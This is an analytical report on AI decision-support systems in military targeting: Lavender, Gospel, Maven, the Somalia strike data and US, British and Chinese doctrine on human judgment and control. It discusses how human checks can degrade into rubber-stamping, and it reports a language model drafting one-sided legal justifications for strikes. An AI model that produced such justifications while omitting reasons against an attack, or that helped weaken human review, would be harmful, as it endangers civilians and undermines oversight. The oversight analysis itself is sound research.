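According to a longer statement from the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, a trained analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Nobody may treat a person's presence in the database as sufficient grounds. The IDF also says that staff assess the expected civilian harm for each strike and not by category, which contradicts the alleged allowance of 15 or 20.

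Articles of War's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) cites Israeli experts who place both Lavender and Gospel at the "very preliminary stages" of creating a target. Even if they are right, an early stage still determines whom people consider at later stages.

Much of the military's reply describes what the rules require, whereas the insiders say that people did not follow the rules or were allowed not to. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) concludes that the military is describing how its tools should work, while the insiders are describing how soldiers used them. This explains much of the disagreement over checking, but not the disagreement over whether Lavender predicts anything.

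### What is established about Lavender

The IDF acknowledge that Lavender exists and that it organises data about suspected militants. In a February 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, publicly presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" by scoring people. According to +972 Magazine, he said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another program based on the same technology.

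The lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that they use AI to predict who is a terrorist, unless they had stopped using the tool by 2024 or do not count ranking as prediction. It doesn't establish that the tool was Lavender or confirm the 37,000 names, the 90 percent or the 20 seconds.

Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning, in which builders have a list of known militants but no list of confirmed civilians. In a simple version, the model learns to tell people on the list from everyone else, so its raw score estimates the chance that a person is on the list rather than the chance that the person is a militant. If the list contains a quarter of all militants, someone with an 80 percent chance of being a militant gets a raw score of only 0.2. Builders can correct this by multiplying the score by four, but only if the known militants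 are a random sample of all militants. One of the +972 officers said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If so, the list would have contained mostly senior people, while the army was using the model to find junior ones.

The method can work when its assumptions hold, so Human Rights Watch is too harsh in saying that it relies largely on guesswork. But the IDF have published nothing that would let anyone check whether those assumptions held in Gaza.

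### How much does "90 percent accurate" tell us?

Even if the reported figure is genuine, it is unclear what staff counted as correct. +972 Magazine says they checked for "affiliation with Hamas". The IDF's procedure requires membership of an organised armed group or direct participation in hostilities. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry could therefore count as correct in the test without being a lawful target.

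The threshold may also have changed after the test. In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024), Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, puts Hamas's armed wing at 30,000 to 40,000 members when the war began and Islamic Jihad at a few thousand more. If 90 percent of 37,000 names were correct, the list contained 33,300 militants, or about three-quarters of the two groups' combined membership even on the highest estimate. That would be remarkable for a force that had not been tracking junior members. It seems more likely that the 90 percent figure came from a shorter list and that a smaller share of the names was correct when the list was longest.

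*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that by +972's account the IDF considered a 10 percent misidentification rate tolerable. That rate is an average across the list. If the scores ranked people sensibly, those just above the threshold were less than 90 percent likely to be militants. Striking them on the score alone would mean treating a wrongful strike as less than nine times as bad as failing to strike a militant, even before counting the harm to families in the house.

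### The dispute over seconds

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports of officers approving strikes in seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. They cite the Washington Post investigation, whose range of three minutes to five hours is evidence against 20 seconds as the normal practice. But the investigation also reports periods when checking a target's sex was enough, which is what B. said he did in 20 seconds. The footnote's claim that commanders chose the confidence level is more convincing.

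Schmitt thinks critics have isolated the 20 seconds from the longer series of checks around it, though he says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF use the system. The Israeli air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in its first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps 10 military lawyers were on duty to review them. That would leave each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but much longer than 20 seconds. These strikes came before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists. In the comments below Elliott's article, a former military lawyer named Cox objects that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott trusts unnamed sources too readily.

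The insiders' dates are hard to reconcile. The army reportedly approved the lists about two weeks into the war, but one officer told +972 that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two.

The number of seconds an analyst spends on a check probably matters less than whether the check brings in new information. In the invented example, 48 percent of the people on the loose list are combatants. If a fifth of the civilians on it are women, removing all the women raises that share to only 53 percent, however long the analyst takes. If the analyst instead keeps only the names that a separate source confirms, and that source confirms 95 percent of the combatants and 10 percent of the civilians, the share rises to 90 percent. Requiring confirmation from a second, equally good source would raise it to 99 percent. Both sources have to be independent of the original data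 and of each other, since two reports about the same borrowed phone would repeat the same mistake. On these numbers, cutting the requirement from two sources to one would increase the share of wrong names from about 1 percent to 10 percent, and dropping the requirement would increase it to 52 percent.

### Gospel

According to the Washington Post, Gospel combines the estimates of hundreds of algorithms that search satellite images, intercepted messages and social media. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said analysts once found 50 new targets in Gaza a year and the machine produced 100 a day. The IDF confirms that Gospel suggests objects for analysts to study, and says an analyst must examine the basis of each suggestion before anyone can approve it as a target.

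The dispute over Gospel is more about the classes of target it identifies than about the scores it assigns. Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, says these classes include military sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts quoted in those reports described power targets as civilian structures that the military attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. If that is accurate, Gospel could identify every such building correctly and still propose unlawful targets, because the error would be in how the class was defined. The IDF say their definition of a target follows international law.

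Nobody has published an error rate for Gospel. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported both Israel's claim of precise targeting and independent estimates that the war had damaged or destroyed roughly one in three buildings in Gaza. Those estimates don't show how many of the system's suggestions were wrong.

Senior commanders may not have known which suggestions came from software. Former officials told the Washington Post that an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's. One of the officials doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew which findings came from an algorithm.

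## How headquarters staff turn outputs into decisions

A system's output, such as a yellow box on a map or a name on a list, has no effect until someone in a headquarters checks it and passes it on. The fullest public account of this work covers the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the corps and its contractors developed the Maven Smart System. Probasco and colleagues from CSET and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, watched one development exercise, and received data from the corps. They studied how the Army had obtained useful software, and did not set out to measure how often the staff or the software picked the right target.

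### From a poor trial to a working cell

The corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. General John Cogbill, one of the corps's leaders, said the series began in 2020 as "just a fires exercise" ("fires" covers artillery, missiles and bombs) (MeriTalk, 2024). Software searched images of a wide area for possible targets, and the staff sent those targets digitally to a unit that could shoot at them. The first trial, in August 2020, went poorly, and one soldier bluntly said early on that the software didn't work.

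After that, the companies revised the software in 90-day cycles, and soldiers tried each version in an exercise. The exercises began with simple simulations and progressed to live fire against practice targets. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged progress more by how efficiently the staff handled targets than by technical milestones. Sometimes the programme gave two companies the same task and compared the results.

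Company engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. Some also went with the corps on deployments abroad. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate in changing weather, they could report the problem directly to engineers who could fix it. Sometimes they switched a weak algorithm off instead. A headquarters that receives Maven as a finished product, without years of exercises or engineers working alongside its staff, may not get the same results.

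### What the figure of 20 counts

Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps' cell had roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

The two numbers probably cover different groups of people. The 20 are the members of one cell, whereas the 2,000 seem to include people who supported the Iraq cell from outside. The 20 do not include the visiting engineers or the staff of the companies behind the software (at least 21 companies and perhaps as many as 70). The 2,000 from 2003 may also leave out contractors, but Probasco does not break down either number.

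The Iraq cell also worked in a real war, while the corps matched its performance in exercises. Probasco doesn't say whether "performance" means the number of targets, the time spent on each, or the share that were correct. She gives no error rate, so the newer cell could have been equally fast and made more mistakes.

Later accounts also describe the comparison inconsistently. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, but CSIS attributes it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. The original comparison was with a cell that handled time-critical targets, yet the 2026 study cites the result as a success in deliberate targeting, where staff have more time for checks.

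Much of the saving in staff may have come from less time spent gathering data. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before these tools staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. If that was true of the 2,000 people in 2003, their analysis added up to the work of 60 full-time staff. Putting all the data in one place could then have cut the number from 2,000 to 60 without any software that recognises targets. Cukor was speaking loosely, so this is only a rough estimate.

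A small team can now plausibly do work that once needed a far larger one, but the 100-to-1 ratio does not measure what AI contributed.

Army leaders want to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to look at every case. The goal covers decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one, though the Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* could obscure this. A cell could meet the goal by rejecting 900 obvious mistakes and carefully studying the other 100 in an hour.

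### One target's path across the screen

Suppose that a rocket launcher is parked beside a barn. In a headquarters using Maven, it would pass through these steps:

1. *Detection, by software.* A computer-vision model finds the launcher in a satellite image and draws a box around it.
2. *Confirmation, by an intelligence analyst.* The analyst examines the image, compares it with other reports, and accepts or rejects the label.
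3. *Pairing with a weapon, by a fires officer.* This officer belongs to the fire support element, the staff group that coordinates artillery and air strikes. The software ranks the units that could hit the launcher, and the officer chooses one.
4. *Legal and civilian-harm checks, by a military lawyer and the targeting staff.* The lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful. The staff estimate how many people in and around the barn the weapon would kill or injure.
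5. *Approval, by the commander or an officer with delegated authority.*
6. *Attack, by the firing unit.* Once a person has approved the strike, Maven passes the order to the Army's artillery software, and the battery fires.
7. *Assessment, by intelligence analysts.* They study new images to see whether the strike worked and store the result in Maven.

Most of this sequence comes from Probasco and CSIS. Neither names the post responsible for step 4, so the one given here follows ordinary American practice. CSIS's description of the Pentagon's public demonstrations goes straight from choosing an aircraft to ordering the strike. Probasco says the corps filters out unlawful targets before it assigns a weapon. That order works for deciding whether a launcher is a military object, but the expected harm to civilians depends on the weapon, so somebody has to estimate it again if the fires officer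 changes the weapon.

Software may already be doing some of the lawyer's work. Air Force Times reports that the Claude model inside Maven drafted a legal justification for each strike in the war with Iran. A lawyer can read such a draft faster than they could write one, but because a justification is an argument for attacking, the lawyer would still have to look for reasons against the strike that the draft left out. The same article cites a Politico report that US Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one shortly before the war.

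The analyst's check in step 2 catches false positives much better than false negatives. An analyst who looks only at objects the software has boxed won't see a launcher it missed, and nobody has time to search all the other images. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images.

A correct detection can also give the staff very little information. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends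 died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion about the men inside.

### Supplying the guns

Faster targeting uses up ammunition faster. Resupply is the first of two case studies in *Beyond Targeting*, the July 2026 study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The tools it describes are proposals, so the expected savings are estimates.

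Maven already holds the list of planned targets, and software could use it to work out how many shells each battery will need. In a separate project, the Army is trying to replace the batteries' unreliable stock reports with digital ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose adding the locations of trucks, drivers and depots, and a live map of usable and dangerous roads. Software could then draft a delivery plan in minutes.

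Under the proposal, logistics staff would review and refine the plan, and the appropriate commander would decide when to send the order for more ammunition. The commanders whose areas the convoy crosses must still agree to its route. Staff could use the time they save to react sooner or to compare more plans, but only comparing more plans gives them a better chance of catching a mistake.

The two researchers compare the problem with parcel delivery, which companies such as UPS already plan with algorithms. They acknowledge that UPS does not deliver off-road or in a combat zone. A parcel company also doesn't have to decide which customer would suffer most from running out, or whether a delivery justifies risking a driver's life.

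### Planning a day of air strikes

The second case study covers the 72 hours of planning before each day of American air operations. Planners routinely handle hundreds of targets per cycle and must arrange aircraft, crews, weapons, refuelling and radio frequencies for each one. The table shows how Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would divide the work. The teams come from the Air Force's list for its air operations centres, and this report matches them to the stages by name.

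| Stage and hours before flying | Team | What software could do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance (72–60) | Strategy Guidance Team | Outside the study | Set aims and priorities |
| Target list (60–36) | Targeting Effects Team | Keep one current list for every command | Nominate and rank targets |
| Choice of weapons (48–18) | Master Air Attack Plan Team, with flying units | Show which weapons, aircraft and crews are available | Choose weapons and plan each mission |
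| Allocation (48–18) | Master Air Attack Plan Team | Match aircraft to missions and schedule them | Review and adjust the schedule |
| Orders (18–12) | Air Tasking Order Production Team | Write the orders and instructions | Check and approve them |

Allocation suits software because one late change can affect the whole plan. Adding an urgent target may take an aircraft from another mission, which then needs a new tanker and a new time slot. In 2003 General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq, was repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a few dozen targets that had become urgent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce a new schedule in minutes. They think the step might take a few hours with human review, instead of 12 to 18.

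Experienced planners would still choose the weapons. This choice is hard for software partly because it depends on the commander's purpose. A building may need one kind of bomb if the aim is to close it temporarily and another if the aim is to destroy what is inside.

Planners do some of their work only because the software lacks the facts. In one example from the study, a target requires four cruise missiles, and a squadron has two free pilots and two aircraft that can carry two missiles each. The software would match the squadron to the target, but it can't check whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile unless the squadron has shared its records, so today somebody has to call and ask. Better records would make that call unnecessary, but the planner could not learn from any record how badly the commander wants the building damaged.

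According to the study, software could speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. The 60-hour figure counts a 12-hour overlap between stages twice. The stages run from 60 hours to 12 hours before the first flight, which is 48 hours. Even if software and reviewers finished them instantly, the 12 hours of guidance at the start and the 12 hours between the finished order and the first flight would remain, so the cycle could not shrink below about a day unless those periods also became shorter.

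### How well did Maven recognise objects?

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are now out of date. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The earliest models had done worse. According to Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), their accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was below 30 percent, and at times below 10.

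CSIS says that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no new accuracy figures. Computer vision has advanced a great deal in that time, so the version used in 2026 may well have scored higher than 60 percent, but we can't assume that it had overtaken the analysts in fog or against camouflage.

Software that is less accurate than an analyst can still identify more vehicles if it examines more images, so the old figures don't show that people should have done the work without Maven. Suppose an analyst has time to examine 100 images, each containing one vehicle, and correctly identifies 84 vehicles. Software that examines 10,000 such images and gets 60 percent right identifies 6,000. It mislabels or misses the other 4,000, and the staff won't know which ones unless they check. The percentage also doesn't separate false positives from false negatives.

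Confidence scores may not help the analyst decide what to check. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. If an officer had used that score in the decision rule from the previous section, about three in four of the approved targets would have been wrong.

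### Is faster work better work?

Officials mostly describe Maven's benefits in terms of speed, but the figures cited here don't measure whether staff chose the right targets. Admiral Cooper said that AI tools could turn hours or days of work into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). An unnamed official told Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. CSIS writes that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before Maven.

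CSIS also says that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment. This is plausible because staff no longer have to copy coordinates between eight or nine systems, which took time without improving decisions. They will also make fewer copying errors, and sharing one current list makes them less likely to strike a place that colleagues have put off limits.

But a headquarters can also save time by examining each target less. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see software move information quickly may underestimate how much time and how many people the remaining judgments need. They also expect staff who believe the system has already done the cross-checking to do less of it themselves. If analysts used to spend an hour collecting reports and ten minutes thinking about them, software that removes the hour is an improvement only if analysts still spend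 the ten minutes thinking. A commander who then asks for seven times as many targets will use up the time saved and may push analysts to spend less than ten minutes thinking about each one.

Exercise organisers could test this directly by giving the same scenario to one staff with Maven and another without it. They know where they put the practice targets, so they could count each staff's wrong and missed targets and time how long each took. Probasco reports that the programme hired a company to test the software continuously, but she publishes no such comparison.

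### Somalia before and after Maven

The nearest thing to a public comparison from real operations is an analysis of American strikes in Somalia by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and the news site the Intercept. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that Maven reached a base used by American special forces there in December 2017. The analysis counts strikes and civilian deaths in the two years before that date and the two years after it. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

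| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths roughly tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher death toll per strike.

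The increase in the share of harmful strikes, from 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153), could be due to chance. With numbers this small, a gap that large would appear roughly one time in four even if nothing about the strikes had changed.

Any of several other changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths without AI. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This relaxed rules that had required commanders there to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

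Outsiders usually cannot tell which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. Airwars describes one exception, in which Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from those strikes.

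Using official casualty counts would not make the Somalia comparison much more reliable. After a strike near El Buur in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child had died, and its spokesman called this the command's first confirmed case of civilian casualties in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2019). Airwars's minimum civilian casualty count for the same period is far higher.

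A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somalia figures don't support that claim, but they also don't show that Maven caused the additional deaths. They concern an early tool for finding objects in drone video, which did much less than the platform headquarters use today. Recording where AI was used in each strike and which checks people carried out would allow a much better test.

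## What doctrine means by human judgment and human control

Officials who defend military AI often promise that a person stays in charge. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That promise would be kept whether a targeting cell studied each target for an hour or just clicked through a list.

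### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons into similar categories with different names.

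| Common phrase | Closest category in the directive | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon | Selects a target or a specific group of targets |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Can stop attacks on targets that the weapon selects |
| Out of the loop | Any other autonomous weapon | Activates the weapon and need do nothing more |

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so a single approval can cover a dozen attacks. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse such categories of weapon, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

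Lauren Kahn, writing for Perry World House, cites a Navy flight manual's instruction that F/A-18 pilots stay "out of the loop" during a catapult launch but monitor it closely. By the definitions above, those pilots are on the loop. They keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets a better angle than they would, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely, so more human control is not always safer. But a flight computer gets constant feedback from the aircraft, while targeting software may never receive data showing that it identified the wrong house.

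Engineers use a finer scale. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguished ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if a person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
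7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Levels 1 to 5 keep a person in the loop, and level 6 puts the person on the loop. From level 7 upward, the person can stop only actions that are still under way.

The three researchers also divided work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. For decision support, this division matters more than the ten levels do. Suppose software searches 10,000 images, shows an analyst the 100 with detections, and leaves every strike to a commander. People are in the loop for the strikes, but nobody looks at the other 9,900 images.

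Software can also narrow a person's choices well before it acts on its own. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect this at the second of their five levels of autonomy, where software only ranks options and predicts outcomes. They write that early intelligence and surveillance systems have shown this effect, but give no figures.

### The same button, different choices

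In this invented example, two headquarters each receive a report of a rocket launcher in a farmyard. Both require an officer to press "Approve" before a battery fires, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale.

The first officer sees a label reading "launcher, 94 percent", a recommended battery, and buttons marked "Approve" and "Reject". The image is on a network the officer cannot access. Pressing "Reject" opens a form that goes to a colonel, and the next request arrives in 40 seconds.

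The second officer sees the same label and buttons, but also the image, the date it was taken and a separate report from a drone crew. The screen has an option to watch the yard for another hour. Rejecting the target takes one click, and colleagues discuss the rejections the next morning.

Suppose the image is four days old and the launcher has left. The second officer can tell from the date and the drone report, but the first could reject the target only on a hunch and would have to defend it to a colonel. Both officers are in the loop, and both systems have the same level of automation.

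### Judgment, control and teaming

American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build weapons that let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kahn describes the wording as deliberate, because it covers the full range of systems and keeps people responsible even for those they do not steer. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to activate a weapon. The weakness of the phrase is the word "appropriate", which has lacked a clear definition, as Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

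Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control" in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It suggests a power to direct or stop the machine, and it has no agreed definition either. In January 2026 NATO's Science and Technology Organization published a study of it. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), the researchers treat such control as part of a whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines rather than as a single feature. They list 17 ways to support it, from technical design to training, and want people to attend to it throughout a system's life.

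This broad view suits decision support better than the loop terms do. A closed network, a form and a heavy workload separated the two officers in the farmyard example, and a description of the button would include none of these. The drawback is that a commander may find it hard to identify when control has been lost.

Annett and Giordano prefer "meaningful human involvement", which they define as the sustained ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override system outputs". People can have this ability when they make the decision or through "upstream design authority". The "and/or" makes this definition too broad. Read literally, it would include the first officer, who can allow a strike, and an engineer who chose a default setting two years earlier. Annett and Giordano clearly intend a stricter standard, since they also require involvement to be active and informed.

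"Human-machine teaming", a theme of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), refers to a division of labour, but the term does not specify which member of the team can overrule the other. According to ExecutiveGov (2025), the note predicts that AI will improve airmen's performance, but warns that the technology lacks reasoning and sensitivity to context and that some processes call for human judgment, especially in high-risk situations.

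### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator, although three senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop, and the Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS was wrong to cite it for the claim that an operator has "always been in the loop".

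The directive requires the armed services to test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. It also requires them to give trained operators controls that are easy to understand, to use data sources that staff can audit, and to certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces the directive to 2012 and dates its latest update to January 2023. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June 2026, ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the 3 September deadline.

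The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". An analyst who recognised a mistaken strike in the damage photographs and had the model corrected would arguably meet this definition, even if nobody could have stopped the strike. The accountability section makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and for preventing ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but it doesn't mention mistaken attacks.

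In an earlier memorandum, dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put more weight on speed. The memorandum set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the strategy's seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it). The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment or human control.

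Hegseth also created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Because Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than statute, the board could perhaps waive parts of it, though the memorandum does not mention the directive.

Congress may put the judgment requirement into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and explain what systems must provide. According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise such judgment, which would extend the requirement to decision support. Liang lists what systems would have to provide, including supervision by operators, a way to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Almost all of these are features of the machine,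 so a headquarters could buy software that has them and still give its reviewers 40 seconds per target. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon has also been slow to carry out its existing policies. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. As of April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 efforts in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts for this work by February, and the council that coordinates it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The count of unfinished efforts doesn't show how safely units use AI, since an unfinished effort may be a minor document, but the vacancies show that few people were available to turn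 general principles into instructions.

### Britain, China and the Shenzhen talks

Britain's rules cover more kinds of software. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across defence, including tools that only inform a decision. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase, this wording leaves open what is appropriate.

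China publishes much less about how its military staffs work. Chinese military writers describe a shift to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps commanders decide faster. At United Nations talks in 2022, China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed their features. One is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so the ban might not cover a weapon with a working stop command. The proposal concerns weapons, so it doesn't settle how much a Chinese commander may rely on a ranked list of targets.

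President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. A written agreement would still need to define "involved", because the word also describes the first officer in the farmyard example.

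### Does Directive 3000.09 miss decision support?

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways argue that the main American directive on lethal autonomy misses the systems that now matter most. They point out that the directive covers weapons, while software that proposes targets or ranks plans shapes a decision before any person takes part. They think officials have paid little attention to such software because officials presume that it preserves human judgment as long as a human gives the order.

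The wording mostly supports them. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons with software that points out possible targets to an operator or prioritizes selected targets. A ranking program built into a missile battery would come under the directive, while the same program on a headquarters server might not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would remove this oddity by treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

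If the Pentagon classed Maven as part of a weapon, and people still selected each target, Maven would be semi-autonomous and wouldn't need approval from the three senior officials. The Pentagon would still have to meet the directive's requirements for testing, clear controls, auditable data and operator training.

Defenders of the present rules can reply that the rules already cover decision support. The rules of engagement and the law of war bind whoever orders an attack, whatever software the staff used, and American targeting doctrine already makes checking targets part of the staff's job. The Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive restates, also call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and their wording is not limited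 to weapons.

This reply is convincing about who must decide, but less convincing about the quality of the information that person receives. A targeting rule can require an analyst to validate a target without requiring anyone to measure how often the software is wrong in fog. Ordinary procurement rules require testing, but Hegseth's memorandum lists "test and evaluation" among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". The gap is therefore mainly in the rules for testing software and preparing its users.

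Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require a named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They also want the military to keep readable records of a model's reasoning, conduct legal reviews of the software, and have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. These operator reviews would take far more staff time than the other proposals.

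Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about the revision, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of humans into law.

### When is an approval a judgment?

An approval is a judgment only if the person giving it could have reached a different answer for a good reason. To do so, they need time, independent information, competence and the authority to refuse.

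Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that people who supervise fast systems end up approving their output without checking it. It proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake but not to open a second report about a building, so a similar rule for target lists would need a much longer minimum.

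*Independent information.* A check needs a source independent of the system's own data, as with the Lavender lists. Even then, several sources can agree and be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in on his Ranger platoon. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos does not explain why the reports agreed, but if the snipers and gunners knew about the intercepts, they may have been primed to see an enemy. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

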